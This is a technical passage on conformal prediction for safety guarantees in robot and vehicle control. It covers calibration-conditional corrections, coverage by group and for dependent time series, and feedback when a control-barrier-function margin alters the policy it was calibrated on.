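Lindemann and colleagues describe how to check the Beta law in simulation by calibrating many times, testing each threshold on a batch of fresh samples and plotting the measured coverages. The batches have to be large because small ones add noise to the measured coverage. *Distribution-Free Finite-Sample Guarantees and Split Conformal Prediction* (2022) explains that the number of covered test samples is binomial for a fixed threshold and follows a wider Beta-Binomial distribution over many calibrations. In Lindemann and colleagues' robot example, the largest calibration sets had 1,000 samples and each threshold was tested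 on 500. At those sizes, actual coverage has a standard deviation of 0.7 percentage points and the finite test adds noise of about 1 point, so most of the spread in the plot is test noise.

### Why exchangeability is not enough for the Beta law

Suppose a test team writes 100 scenarios, each with a different fixed score, shuffles them, calibrates on the first 99 and deploys on the last. The 100 scores are exchangeable, and marginal coverage at α = 0.1 is exactly 90%. But the 99 calibration scenarios determine which scenario is left, so coverage given the calibration set is either 100% or 0%, and it is 0% for one shuffle in ten. This conditional coverage does not follow a Beta distribution, and using more scenarios does not bring the coverage of a given threshold closer to 90%.

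For this reason, Angelopoulos and colleagues prove their results about a given calibration set only for i.i.d. data. Even with i.i.d. data, these results do not extend to full conformal prediction, a variant that trains and calibrates on the same data, because its scores depend on each other. Angelopoulos and colleagues construct a score for which this variant has zero coverage on nearly a fraction α of data sets.

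Unlike 100 shuffled scenarios, an infinite exchangeable sequence is i.i.d. given some hidden condition, such as the angle of the crooked camera, by de Finetti's theorem. The Beta law therefore holds for each possible angle, and so also when the angle is unknown. Marques proves this for the long-run share of covered rollouts. The result requires the hidden condition to stay the same throughout deployment.

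### Correcting for an unlucky calibration set

An engineer who wants a calibration-conditional guarantee has to calibrate at a stricter level ᾱ, below α. The simplest choice uses Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far a sample proportion is likely to stray from its expected value. It implies that actual coverage falls more than Δ below the level used in calibration with probability at most e^(−2nΔ²). Setting this equal to δ and solving for Δ gives

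ᾱ = α − √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)).

Vovk derived this correction, and *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2026) applies it to controllers that keep a system inside a safe set. The method takes the k-th smallest score, with k = ⌈(1 − ᾱ)n⌉. It guarantees, with confidence 1 − δ over the calibration draw, that the system stays in the safe set for a whole rollout with probability at least 1 − α.

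For α = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the formula gives ᾱ = 0.061 at n = 1,000 and ᾱ = 0.0135 at n = 200. Below n = 150, ᾱ is negative, so the formula gives no threshold.

Much of this cost comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which is loose for proportions near 0 or 1. An exact correction is available for continuous scores. Let s* be the score with exactly 1 − α coverage. The threshold falls short of s* only if at most n − k of the calibration scores lie above s*. The number of scores above s* is binomial with n trials and probability α, so the engineer picks the smallest k for which

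probability(Binomial(n, α) ≤ n − k) ≤ δ.

Vovk also gives this version, and Zwart bases a procedure for small calibration sets on an equivalent calculation. The table compares the rank k of the threshold for α = 0.1 and δ = 0.05.

| Calibration rollouts | Marginal guarantee | Hoeffding correction | Exact correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 | 27th | None | 29th |
| 99 | 90th | None | 95th |
| 200 | 181st | 198th | 188th |
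| 1,000 | 901st | 939th | 916th |

So a confidence statement needs at least 29 rollouts, far fewer than 150. The difference grows as α shrinks, because the Hoeffding minimum is proportional to 1/α² and the exact minimum roughly to 1/α. At α = 0.01, the minimum is 14,979 rollouts with Hoeffding and 299 with the exact calculation. Lindemann and colleagues list another closed formula, suited to small α, whose minimum falls between these two. Closed formulas are convenient in proofs, but there is little reason to use them in practice when a computer can do the exact calculation.

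Whichever correction a team chooses, its threshold can still cover less than the target, with probability up to δ. If twenty teams each calibrate once with δ = 0.05, this may happen to about one of them, and that team cannot tell from its calibration scores.

### Averages over start states

Suppose 90% of rollouts start with the pedestrian in full view, and 10% start with the pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked van. The pedestrian stays in the tube in 98% of the open starts but in only 18% of the van starts. Coverage is then

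0.9 × 0.98 + 0.1 × 0.18 = 0.90.

The system meets its 90% target, although the pedestrian leaves the tube in 82% of the van starts. More calibration rollouts would only give a more precise estimate of the same average over start states. A calibration-conditional guarantee has the same weakness, because it fixes the calibration set but still averages over start states. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, give a medical example in which a doctor's predictions are right for 95% of patients overall but for none of those under 25.

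If the engineer knows which groups matter, they can set a separate threshold for each one, and the rank proof then applies within each group. For a 90% target, every group needs at least nine rollouts. If the engineer draws 99 rollouts at random, there is a 33% chance that fewer than nine of them are van starts, which leaves that group with an infinite threshold. Recording extra van starts solves this, because coverage within a group does not depend on how common the group is. The engineer has to define the groups before calibration, and the car has to detect at the start of a rollout which group it is in.

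The engineer cannot extend this guarantee to every start state. Positions and speeds vary continuously, so the same start state almost never occurs twice. Vovk, adapting a result by the statisticians Jing Lei and Larry Wasserman, proved that guaranteeing exact coverage at every start state for every possible distribution is useless in practice. At almost every start state, any method that does so must return an infinitely large prediction region with probability at least 1 − α.

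The proof takes a start state x and any outcome y, even an absurd one such as a pedestrian ending up a kilometre away, and compares the real world with an imagined one. The two are identical except that in the imagined world, one rollout in a million starts exactly at x and ends in y. There, x always leads to y, so the method's prediction for x must include y with probability at least 1 − α. But 1,000 calibration rollouts from the imagined world have a 99.9% chance of containing none of these special rollouts, and in that case they are distributed as in the real world. The prediction must therefore include y in the real world with almost the same probability. Because the special rollouts can be made arbitrarily rare, that probability must also be at least 1 − α. Since y was arbitrary, the same holds for every outcome.

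This argument relies on requiring the guarantee to hold for every possible distribution. An engineer can avoid its conclusion by assuming that similar start states lead to similar errors, but then has to defend that assumption.

A more modest aim is to keep the miss rate at or below α in every group that makes up at least a share g of all rollouts, without naming the groups. Calibrating at level αg achieves this, because if the overall miss rate is at most αg, no group that large can have a miss rate above α. For α = 0.1 and groups of at least 5%, the level is 0.005, which takes 199 rollouts and gives a much wider tube. Barber and colleagues prove that no method that protects all such groups can do essentially better. Naming a few groups in advance therefore takes far fewer rollouts.

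*PAC-style Bounds on the Conditional Validity of Conformal Predictors* (Colombo, 2026) applies the same arithmetic to an ordinary threshold. At most a share g of start states can have a miss rate above α/g. With α = 0.1, at most 20% of start states can have a miss rate above 50%. The bound is nearly tight in the van example, where at most 12% of start states could have a miss rate of 82% and 10% do.

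Colombo also derives a sharper bound from the variance of coverage across inputs, which is estimated by averaging hits and misses over a few nearest neighbours of each input. In tests on four data sets with a 95% target, the estimated variance was between 0.007 and 0.015. A true variance of 0.01 would mean that at least 90% of inputs have coverage of 65% or more, compared with 50% under the simpler bound. The sharper bound is valid only if the error of the variance estimate has a known limit, which has to come from an assumption. Neither bound identifies which start states are dangerous.

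### One threshold for many rollouts

If a fleet uses one threshold for 10,000 rollouts at α = 0.01, the guarantee allows 100 expected misses. The actual number can be very different because all the rollouts share the threshold, and a threshold that is too low makes every rollout more likely to miss.

Marques derives how strong this dependence is. Suppose c of the first m deployment rollouts were covered. The probability that the next one is covered is then

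(k + c)/(n + 1 + m).

With n = 99 and α = 0.01, k is 99, and the first rollout misses with probability 1%. If it misses, the probability that the next one misses rises to 2/101, or about 2%, because each miss is evidence that the threshold is low. After ten misses in the first 100 rollouts, that probability is 5.5%.

The expected number of misses over 10,000 rollouts is 100 whatever the size of the calibration set, but the spread around it varies. If misses were independent, the standard deviation would be about 10. With a shared threshold, it is about 99 for 99 calibration rollouts, 33 for 999 and 14 for 9,999. With 99 calibration rollouts, the fleet has fewer than 70 misses about half the time, but more than 200 with a probability of 13.5%. An operator who plans for 100 misses therefore also needs to know how large the calibration set was.

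A calibration-conditional guarantee makes the number of misses more predictable. With 299 i.i.d. rollouts and the largest score as the threshold, the engineer has 95% confidence that coverage is at least 99%. If it is, misses in new rollouts are independent and each has a probability of at most 1%, so the chance of more than 120 misses in 10,000 rollouts is at most about 2%.

Some operators may want a guarantee that no deployment rollout misses. The largest of n calibration scores is at least as large as all m deployment scores with probability n/(n + m), because each of the n + m scores is equally likely to be the largest. A 90% guarantee therefore takes nine calibration rollouts for every deployment rollout, or 90,000 for a deployment of 10,000.

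## Calibrating from one long run

Some systems cannot be reset, such as a satellite in orbit or a town square with people in it. The engineer then has one long log instead of many rollouts, and the calibration scores come from its successive time steps. Lee and Matni point out in *Single Trajectory Conformal Prediction* (2024) that calibration on many independently started runs does not cover this case.

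Suppose the car drives around a town centre all day, predicts where the nearest pedestrian will be half a second later, and records the error of each prediction, giving scores S₁, …, Sₙ after n steps. The engineer can still take the k-th smallest score as the threshold q, but q now bounds Sₙ₊₁, the error at the next step, instead of the worst error in a whole rollout. The rank proof no longer applies, because the steps of a run are not exchangeable. In practice, coverage is often close to the target anyway, and recent theory explains why.

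### A street that is calm or crowded

Suppose the street is either calm or crowded. At each step, a calm street becomes crowded with probability 0.01, and a crowded street becomes calm with probability 0.09. In the long run, the street is crowded 10% of the time. Scores are uniform between 0 and 1 metre on a calm street and between 1 and 2 metres on a crowded one. If the street is crowded with probability 0.1 at the start of the run, every score has the same distribution.

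Over three successive steps, the order calm, calm, crowded has probability 0.9 × 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.00891. The order calm, crowded, calm has probability 0.9 × 0.01 × 0.09 = 0.00081. Exchangeability requires these to be equal, but the first is eleven times the second.

This lowers coverage. With nine calibration steps and a 90% target, q is the largest of the nine scores. If the ten scores were exchangeable, the last would have a 10% chance of being the largest. Here the chance is 10.7%, so coverage is 89.3%. The chance is higher because the last step has neighbours on only one side. When it is crowded, fewer of the other nine steps are crowded, on average, than when a middle step is crowded.

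A loss of 0.7 points is small given how strongly each step depends on the one before. Determining when the loss stays small requires a measure of how quickly this dependence fades.

### β-mixing

Suppose we split a run into a past, which ends at step k, and a future, which starts after skipping the next τ steps. We can compare the joint distribution of past and future with the one they would have if the future came from an independent copy of the run. The β-mixing coefficient β(τ) is the total variation distance between these two distributions, at the k that makes it largest. A process is β-mixing if β(τ) approaches zero as τ grows.

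For the street, the calculation takes a few lines. The first step after the gap comes h = τ + 1 steps after the last step before it. If the street was calm before the gap, the probability that it is crowded after it differs from the long-run 10% by 0.1 × 0.9^h. If it was crowded, the difference is 0.9 × 0.9^h. Averaging over the two cases gives

β(τ) = 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.9^h + 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.9^h = 0.18 × 0.9^(τ+1).

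This is 0.162 without a gap and 0.007 with a gap of 30 steps, or 15 seconds. Many standard time series models behave the same way. *Split Conformal Prediction for Dependent Data* (Oliveira, Orenstein and colleagues, 2022) lists several whose coefficients shrink exponentially, provided the process is stationary, meaning the distribution of a stretch of the run does not depend on when the stretch begins.

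### Switching blocks instead of single steps

*Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* bounds the loss of coverage using the distance between the data and a version in which the last point is swapped with an earlier one. In a run with strong short-term dependence, the swap can put a crowded step in the middle of an uncrowded stretch. The distance is then large even if coverage barely drops.

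Barber and Pananjady (2025), in *Predictive inference for time series*, avoid this by moving whole blocks. Take ten scores, of which S₁₀ is the deployment score, and compare

(S₁, S₂, S₈, S₉, S₁₀) with (S₉, S₁₀, S₁, S₂, S₃).

Each list consists of a block of two consecutive scores followed by a block of three, with a gap of five steps in time between the blocks. If the run is stationary, the matching blocks have the same distribution, so the distributions of the two lists can differ only in how one block depends on the other. That dependence is weak if the gap is long enough. But the first list ends with the deployment score, and the second ends with S₃, a calibration score.

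The *switch coefficient* is the total variation distance between the distributions of two such lists. Each score that can take the final place has its own coefficient, and the bound uses their average. In a stationary run, each coefficient is at most 2β(τ), because replacing the blocks with independent ones changes each list's distribution by at most β(τ).

Switch coefficients can be much smaller than this. For example, the rollouts that share a crooked camera are exchangeable, so their switch coefficients are all zero, but their β(τ) never falls to zero because earlier rollouts always give some information about the camera's angle.

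### The bound and its proof

Suppose the engineer trained the predictor on separate data, and the predictor uses the last L observations as input. For a stationary run, Barber and Pananjady prove that

coverage ≥ 1 − α − min over τ of [(τ + L)/(n − L + 1) + 2β(τ)].

The argument is easiest to follow for L = 0.

1. The deployment score is covered exactly when it is at most the (1 − α) quantile of all n + 1 scores, itself included.
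2. Delete τ scores, so that the rest form a list like the first one above, with the deployment score at the end.
3. Replace this list with the one that ends in some other score Sᵢ. The probability that the final score lies below the quantile of its list changes by at most the switch coefficient.
4. Put the deleted scores back. Deleting and restoring τ scores can shift the quantile level by at most τ/(n + 1) in total, because no score's rank moves by more than τ places.
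5. Average over all n + 1 choices of i. In any list of numbers, at least a share 1 − α − τ/(n + 1) lies at or below the quantile of that level, whatever the dependence between them.

The last step replaces the uniform rank used for exchangeable scores. The deletion happens only in the proof, so the engineer runs the ordinary split conformal rule on all n scores.

Suppose n = 1,000 and β(τ) = 0.9^τ. The gap τ must be long enough to reduce dependence without deleting too many scores. At τ = 20, the term 2β(τ) alone lowers guaranteed coverage by 24 percentage points. At τ = 100, that term is negligible, but the deletion lowers guaranteed coverage by 10 points. The best choice is τ = 51, where the loss is 5.1 points from deletion and 0.9 from the remaining dependence. A nominal 90% threshold therefore has guaranteed coverage of 84%, and an engineer who needs 90% would have to calibrate at about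 96%.

| Steps in the run | Best τ | Guaranteed loss is at most |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29 | 38.1 points |
| 1,000 | 51 | 6.0 points |
| 10,000 | 73 | 0.8 points |

The same bound also works for stretches longer than one step. Cutting the 1,000 steps into 50 ten-second windows and scoring each window by its largest error gives a stationary run with n = 50, where skipping τ windows means skipping 20τ steps. If β = 0.9^(20τ), the best τ is 3 and the loss is at most 6.2 points, even though windows from one drive are not exchangeable. The guarantee covers all 20 steps of the next window at once.

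### How much coverage is really lost

Barber and Pananjady measured the actual loss of coverage in a simulation. They gave the predictor the true relationship between input and output, so the scores were pure noise. The noise at each step was the sum of the current random draw and the t draws before it, so steps at most t apart were dependent. They averaged coverage over a million trials per setting, with a 90% target. Coverage was on target for t = 0 and below it for every larger t they tried, and the loss appeared to be proportional to t/n.

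The bound is consistent with this pattern. Noise terms more than t steps apart share no draws, so β(t) = 0 and the loss is at most t/(n + 1), or about one percentage point when t = 10 and n = 1,000.

For other processes the bound can be far too pessimistic. In the street example with nine calibration steps, it guarantees only 57.6%, while the true figure is 89.3%. The bound is this low because it has to hold for every stationary process with the same mixing coefficients, including some whose true figure is much lower than the street's.

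Barber and Pananjady construct a process that loses coverage. With probability b/4, every score in the run is higher than the one before, apart from a negligible chance of a reset. Otherwise the scores are i.i.d. Their bound allows this process a loss of at most b. When the scores keep rising, the next score exceeds everything recorded so far, so the true loss is (1 − α)b/4. With b = 0.06 and a 90% target, that is 1.35 points. So no general bound on the loss in terms of the same quantity can be more than about 4.4 times smaller than theirs. They also show that, without ties, dependence cannot raise coverage by much more than it can lower it, so the tube does not become needlessly wide either.

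Oliveira and colleagues had already shown that the ordinary rule nearly keeps its coverage on stationary β-mixing data, but their bound on the coverage loss is of order √(τ/n) + 2β(τ), up to logarithmic factors. For τ = 51 and n = 1,000, √(τ/n) is 0.23, while τ/n is 0.05. Making the run ten times longer divides √(τ/n) by about three and τ/n by ten.

The square root comes from the method of proof. Oliveira and colleagues first bound how far the coverage of a single computed threshold is likely to stray, and then average. *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage* (2026) notes that this deviation is of order 1/√n even for i.i.d. scores. Barber and Pananjady bound the average directly, so lucky and unlucky calibration runs offset each other. But the older approach has an advantage for an operator, because it also bounds, with high probability, the share of misses over a long test stretch.

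### Keeping only every K-th score

An engineer can also reduce the dependence between scores by keeping only every K-th one. *Conformal Predictions under Markovian Data* (Zheng and Proutiere, 2024) studies this for Markov chains, in which the next state depends on the past only through the present one. If the run is stationary and the predictor was trained on separate data, coverage falls short of the target by at most 2(n/K)β(K).

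With n = 1,000, K = 100 and β(K) = 0.9^K, the shortfall is at most 0.05 points, compared with 6.0 for the full set of scores. But only ten scores remain, and the threshold is the largest of them. The standard deviation of its actual coverage across calibration runs is about 8 points. Thinning is more attractive for a long run. With 100,000 steps, keeping every 150th leaves 666 scores and a shortfall of about 0.02 points.

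Zheng and Proutiere tested both versions on simulated chains, including a random walk that moves around a ring of 20 positions but often stays in place. Coverage approached the target as n grew, and the thinned version's coverage exceeded the target when thinning left few scores. Both versions came close to the target on minute-by-minute returns of the euro against the Swedish krona and on hourly French electricity prices.

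All these calculations need a value for β, which a log does not contain. For the exchange rate, Zheng and Proutiere measured the correlation between returns at increasing time lags and fitted an exponential curve, which gave a decay rate of 0.57 per step. This is a reasonable estimate but a weak basis for a safety guarantee. Correlation captures only linear dependence, and uncorrelated scores can still be strongly dependent. The estimate would also miss any cycle longer than the log, such as the change from summer to winter.

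### Predictors with memory, and training on the same run

A predictor that uses a pedestrian's last few positions is usually more accurate than one that uses only the current position, but it makes the scores dependent even if the observations are exchangeable. For example, if a predictor always guesses that the next value will equal the last one, a single outlier causes two large errors in a row, one at the outlier and one at the next step. The scores are therefore not exchangeable even when the observations are i.i.d., and the rank proof fails.

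The L in the bound accounts for this overlap. For i.i.d. observations, n = 1,000 and L = 20, the loss is at most 20/981, or 2.0 points. With β(τ) = 0.9^τ, the loss is at most 8.2 points, compared with 6.0 without memory. A recurrent network that carries information through the whole run has no fixed L, so the engineer has to either cut off its memory after a set number of steps or analyze the dependence between its scores directly.

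If the predictor is trained on an earlier part of the same run, the first calibration scores tend to be too small, even though the engineer has kept training and calibration data apart. The first calibration steps come right after the last training steps, with the same light and perhaps the same pedestrian.

Barber and Pananjady handle this with a second gap, τ*, at the start of the calibration part. If that part has n₁ steps, they prove that

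coverage ≥ 1 − α − min over τ and τ* of [(τ + ατ* + L)/(n₁ − τ* − L + 1) + 2β(τ) + 2β(τ*)].

The second gap adds little to the loss because the proof multiplies it by α. In the worst case, all τ* suspect scores lie below the threshold, so deleting them reduces the total number of scores but not the number above the threshold. With n₁ = 1,000, L = 0, α = 0.1 and β(τ) = 0.9^τ, the best choice is τ = 50 and τ* = 67, and the loss is at most 7.3 points. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Time Series Forecasting* (2025) also uses a gap after the training data in its proofs.

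### Stable systems mix quickly

Control engineers have a source of information about β that other users of time series lack, because they often know how their system responds to disturbances. Lee and Matni use the example of a linear system

x_(t+1) = A x_t + w_t,

where x_t is the state, w_t is independent Gaussian noise and A describes how the state evolves. The system is stable if the spectral radius ρ of A, the largest absolute value of its eigenvalues, is below 1. Its mixing coefficient at distance k is then at most Γρ^k, where Γ is a constant that grows with the spread of the state and with how far a disturbance can swell before it dies out. If a controller removes a tenth of the car's offset from the lane centre at every step, ρ is 0.9.

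The idea extends to contractive systems, in which two copies that start in different states but receive the same disturbances move closer together. Lee and Matni don't require such a system to be stationary from the start, only to settle eventually into its long-run distribution. A car that begins a metre off centre, for example, takes a while to settle. Lee and Matni's coefficient measures the distance to the long-run distribution.

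However, the car's stability does not show that the scores mix, because the score in the running example depends on pedestrians, and the car's controller does not determine how quickly a festival crowd disperses.

Lee and Matni apply this to *risk-controlling prediction sets*, which use the smallest tube whose average loss over the calibration steps stays within a chosen tolerance. If a step outside the tube counts as a loss of 1 and every other step as 0, the tolerance plays the role of α. The result is calibration-conditional: with confidence 1 − δ over the run, the computed tube misses at most a share α plus an excess γ of steps drawn from the long-run distribution. For the proof, they divide the T steps into d interleaved groups of m steps, each containing every d-th step, and obtain

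γ = √(ln(d/(δ − Tβ(d)))/m).

This requires a lot of data. With δ = 0.05 and β(d) = 0.9^d, the excess is 32 points after 10,000 steps, even with the best d. After a million steps, or nearly six days of driving, it falls to 3.8 points.

### Runs that drift, wear out or end in failure

Mixing alone is not enough for any of these guarantees, because coverage can fall by more than half even when the errors are independent. Suppose a sensor wears out, so that each prediction error is a uniform random number between 0 and 1 metre, plus 1 millimetre for every step so far. The errors are independent, so β(τ) is zero for every τ. After 1,000 steps, the 90% threshold is about 1.55 metres, but the next error is uniform between 1 and 2 metres, so coverage is about 55%. Lengthening the calibration run to 2,000 steps lowers coverage to about 37%.

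A policy that keeps learning during the run breaks stationarity in the same way. Simulations in *Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* show that thresholds that weight recent steps more heavily stay closer to the target under drift and sudden changes. Such thresholds still need their own assumptions about how fast conditions change.

Calibrating from one run is harder when the run ends at the first failure. Suppose a drone's position error stays below half a metre until a motor fails and it crashes. A threshold calibrated during the flight uses only scores from before the crash, so it reflects only a working drone. Asymptotic stationarity does not help either, because if nobody repairs the drone, its long-run distribution is that of a crashed drone. Information about the transition from working to crashed has to come from other drones, which means going back to separate rollouts.

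### Misses that come in clusters

Even for a stationary run, coverage is an average over all the histories that could have preceded the next step, whereas an operator knows the actual history. On the calm or crowded street, suppose the threshold is 1 metre, which covers every calm step and no crowded one. Average coverage is 90%, but the probability of a miss at the next step is 1% after a covered step and 91% after a miss.

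Misses therefore come in spells that last 11 steps on average, or more than five seconds. This leaves 74% of ten-second windows without a miss, compared with 12% if misses were independent. For a car that replans every half second, an isolated miss may do no harm because the next plan corrects it. But during ten misses in a row, the car spends five seconds planning around tubes that don't contain the pedestrian, and this happens when the street is crowded.

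Lee and Matni also prove a result that accounts for the actual history and requires only that the present does not depend on the future. It bounds the next step's risk by the tolerance plus an excess, which is the next step's risk given the history minus a weighted average of each past step's risk given its own history. On the street, with equal weights, the average past risk is about 10%. Once the street is crowded, the next step's risk is 91%, so the excess is 81 points. The theorem still holds, but the engineer can't calculate the excess without already knowing the next step's risk.

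The alternative is to let the threshold depend on the current state. A threshold of 0.91 metres after a calm step and 1.89 metres after a crowded one would give every step a 10% miss probability whatever came before, so misses would no longer cluster. Dai, Wu and Politis (2026), in *Distributional Conformal Prediction for Markov Processes*, estimate such thresholds by using past data to estimate the distribution of the next value given the latest ones. They then convert each observation into its percentile in that distribution. If the estimates are good, the percentiles are nearly i.i.d., so conformal prediction can bound the next percentile, and that bound can be converted back into a bound on the next value.

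Their guarantee for a finite run is again an average over histories. Coverage given the latest values approaches the target only as the run grows without limit, and the proof needs a stationary process with smooth distributions. Oliveira and colleagues set a separate threshold for each of a few groups of steps, such as those that follow a crowded step. This is cruder, but it has a guarantee for finite runs. The error term is larger for rarer groups. In 1,000 steps on the street, about 100 follow a crowded one, but they come from only about nine crowded spells.

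## When the policy uses the bound that was calibrated on it

So far, the engineer could freeze the policy before recording any calibration rollouts. That is impossible if the policy uses the threshold, because the policy is incomplete until calibration is over.

In the car example, once calibration gives q = 1.2 metres, the planner keeps the car 1.7 metres from the pedestrian's predicted position, although the car in the recordings may have passed much closer. The new policy's rollouts have a different distribution of scores from the rollouts the engineer used to compute the 1.2 metres. Recording new rollouts gives a new threshold, which changes the policy again. In their work on cars and pedestrians, Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues call this a "chicken-and-egg" problem.

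Suppose, for example, that pedestrians get bolder when the car gives them more room, so that when the car uses a threshold of r metres, the 90th percentile of the scores is 0.6 + 0.5r metres. Recordings of a car that uses no tube (r = 0) give a threshold of 0.6. When the car uses that threshold, the 90th percentile rises to 0.9, so coverage is below 90%. Repeated recalibration gives 0.9, then 1.05, then 1.125, and each threshold is too small for the policy that uses it. The thresholds approach 1.2, the only value that equals the 90th percentile of the scores that result from using it. If the 90th percentile were 0.6 + 1.1r instead, there would be no such value, and the thresholds would grow without limit.

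The feedback can also be harmless. If extra room makes pedestrians calmer, the scores shrink and the old threshold covers more than 90% of them.

### Reacting pedestrians and unfamiliar states

A policy can change its own scores because other agents react to it. In the model that Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues use, the pedestrian's next position depends on their current position, their intentions, and the car's position and actions. The same pedestrian with the same intentions would therefore take a different path if the car followed a different policy. In the CARLA study, Lindemann and colleagues assumed that this does not happen.

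The scores can also change even when nobody reacts to the car. Suppose the score measures the model's error in predicting the car's own motion. A larger safety margin makes the car swerve wider, onto a gravel shoulder where the model is less accurate. The calibration rollouts contain little driving on gravel, so the scores change even though the gravel itself has not.

The two cases require different data. A test driver can measure the model's error on gravel before the new policy exists, because the error depends only on the car's state and on the steering and braking commands. Pedestrians' reactions are harder to measure in advance, since they may depend on how the car moved throughout its approach.

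In both cases, the starting states and all other sources of randomness can keep the same distribution. Exchangeability fails only because the policy is different.

### Control barrier functions

Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues' 2026 paper on controllers gives an example you can work out by hand. It uses a *control barrier function*, a standard tool for keeping a system inside a safe set.

A control barrier function h assigns a number to every state, which is zero or more if the state is safe and negative if it is not. For a robot near a wall, h can be the distance to the wall. The controller may let h fall, but only at a rate proportional to h itself:

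h′ ≥ −γh,

where h′ is the rate of change of h and γ is a positive constant. With γ = 0.5 per second, a robot 10 metres from the wall may approach it at up to 5 metres per second. At 1 metre the limit is 0.5 metres per second, and at the wall it is zero. Under this condition h shrinks no faster than e^(−γt), so it never becomes negative. At every moment, the controller takes the command it would prefer for its task and changes it as little as possible to meet the condition.

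The controller has to predict h′ from a model. If the model's predicted velocity can be wrong by up to r, the controller can allow for this with a stricter condition:

predicted h′ ≥ −γh + r‖∇h‖.

Here ‖∇h‖ is how steeply h changes with the state, and it equals 1 when h is the distance to a wall. The true h′ differs from the prediction by at most r‖∇h‖, so it still meets the original condition.

The error limit only has to hold in the states the robot visits. This suggests setting the margin r by conformal prediction, where each rollout's score is its largest model error and r is the conformal threshold computed from those scores.

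### A margin that makes every rollout unsafe

The example can be read as a robot on a straight track, where x is its distance from a wall in metres. The command u is a velocity away from the wall, and the model assumes that the robot moves at that velocity, so x′ = u. The true dynamics are x′ = −(1 + x)u, so the robot moves in the opposite direction, and its speed for a given command increases with its distance from the wall. Starting positions are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, a rollout lasts T = 2 seconds, α is 0.1 and γ is 0.5.

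1. *Calibration rollouts.* The calibration policy always commands u = −0.3, which should drive the robot towards the wall. The robot instead moves away at a speed of 0.3(1 + x). From a start x₀, its position is x(t) = (1 + x₀)e^(0.3t) − 1, which only increases, so every rollout is safe.

2. *Scores.* The model error is the true velocity minus the predicted one, −(1 + x)u − u = −(2 + x)u. With u = −0.3 its size is 0.3(2 + x), which is largest at the end of the rollout. The score is therefore 0.3(1 + (1 + x₀)e^0.6), which runs from 0.85 for x₀ = 0 to 1.39 for x₀ = 1.

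3. *Margin.* The score increases with x₀, so its 90th percentile belongs to x₀ = 0.9. This gives r = 0.3(1 + 1.9 × 1.822) = 1.34. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues use this exact percentile instead of an estimate from a sample, so bad luck in calibration plays no part.

4. *New controller.* With h = x, the stricter condition is u ≥ 1.34 − 0.5x. The preferred command is still −0.3, which violates the condition everywhere between 0 and 1. The controller therefore commands u = 1.34 − 0.5x, a strong push away from the wall.

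5. *Outcome.* Because the motor runs backwards, the robot moves towards the wall at (1 + x)(1.34 − 0.5x), which is at least 1.34 metres per second. Even from the farthest start, x₀ = 1, it reaches the wall after 0.63 seconds and then crosses it.

| | Calibration policy | Controller with the margin |
|---|---|---|
| Command between x = 0 and x = 1 | −0.3 | 0.84 to 1.34 |
| Largest model error in a rollout | 0.85 to 1.39 | 2.68 to 2.73 |
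| Rollouts with error at most 1.34 | 90% | 0% |
| Safe rollouts | 100% | 0% |

The model error is proportional to the size of the command, so the margin increases the error by forcing a larger command. At the wall, a margin of r leads to a command of r and an error of 2r. Recalibrating on the new rollouts makes the problem worse by raising the margin from 1.34 to 2.73, then to 6.6, then to 17.9.

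No margin works here, because with any r, the error exceeds r in more than 10% of the resulting rollouts. If r is 0.15 or more, the error exceeds r immediately from every start close to the wall, and these starts make up at least 16% of rollouts. If r is below 0.15, the controller's first command is −0.3 in the rollouts that start farthest from the wall, which are more than 10% of the total, and the error there is at least 0.78. The margin causes all of the crashes, because without it the controller would never command a positive velocity and the robot would be safe from every start.

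The example is extreme because the model has the wrong sign. A single calibration rollout would reveal this, since the robot moves away when told to approach. If the robot instead moved in the commanded direction at 80% of the commanded speed, the same calibration would give a margin of 0.06. The resulting controller would never command more than 0.3 in either direction while the robot was in the safe set. The error would therefore stay within the margin and the robot would be safe, even though the new policy would still differ from the calibration policy.

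More ordinary systems fall between these cases. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues simulated a robot in a maze of 17 round obstacles that deflected it when it came near. A threshold that was calibrated once and never updated covered only 66.8% of later rollouts, against a target of 90%. The robot still stayed safe in all of them, because a model error larger than the margin does not necessarily point towards an obstacle. Calibrating once worked well on an inverted pendulum, which a controller has to keep upright.

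### Conformal robustness and its assumption

This example targets a method from Hsu and Tsukamoto (2025), which they call conformal robustness in *Statistical Guarantees in Data-Driven Nonlinear Control*. They train a model of the system, record separate calibration trajectories and take a conformal threshold of the largest model errors. They use that threshold as the margin for a control barrier function, which keeps the system away from danger. A parallel version uses a control Lyapunov function, which makes the system settle at a target state.

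The safety theorem covers trajectories that start in the safe set. If the new trajectory's score is exchangeable with the calibration scores, any sufficiently smooth controller that meets the stricter condition keeps the system safe over the whole horizon with probability at least 1 − α. The guarantee is marginal and requires no knowledge of the true dynamics or assumption about the form of the errors, whereas earlier robust controllers required a known upper limit on the error.

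The proof is sound. It assumes exchangeable scores, and the scores of the robot at the wall are not exchangeable, so the robot is not a counterexample. The disagreement is about whether an engineer can meet that assumption. Hsu and Tsukamoto assume exchangeable scores and explicitly allow the control inputs to differ between trajectories. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues answer that exchangeability in practice requires a policy fixed in advance, and that a policy built from the threshold cannot be.

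This objection is right about most systems, but not all. If the model error comes from something the controller cannot influence, such as a gust of wind that adds the same velocity whatever the robot does, the scores have the same distribution under every controller, so the assumption holds even though the policy changed. An engineer who relies on it has to argue that the controller cannot influence the error, but in a learned model the error usually depends on both the state and the command.

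For scores that are not exchangeable, Hsu and Tsukamoto use the weighted thresholds of *Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* and accept the coverage gap. This gives no useful guarantee for the robot at the wall. Its calibration and deployment scores never overlap, so every total variation distance in the gap is 1 and the gap equals the total weight on the calibration scores. A finite threshold requires that weight to be at least 1 − α, so the guaranteed coverage is at most 1 − α − (1 − α) = 0.

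Another part of Hsu and Tsukamoto's method comes close to a solution. When the controller can meet the barrier condition only approximately, they record a second set of trajectories under the finished controller, with the margin applied, to measure the violations. But they still take the limit on the model error from the first set. Computing the model errors in the second set as well would show whether the margin holds for the controller that uses it.

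### Performative equilibrium

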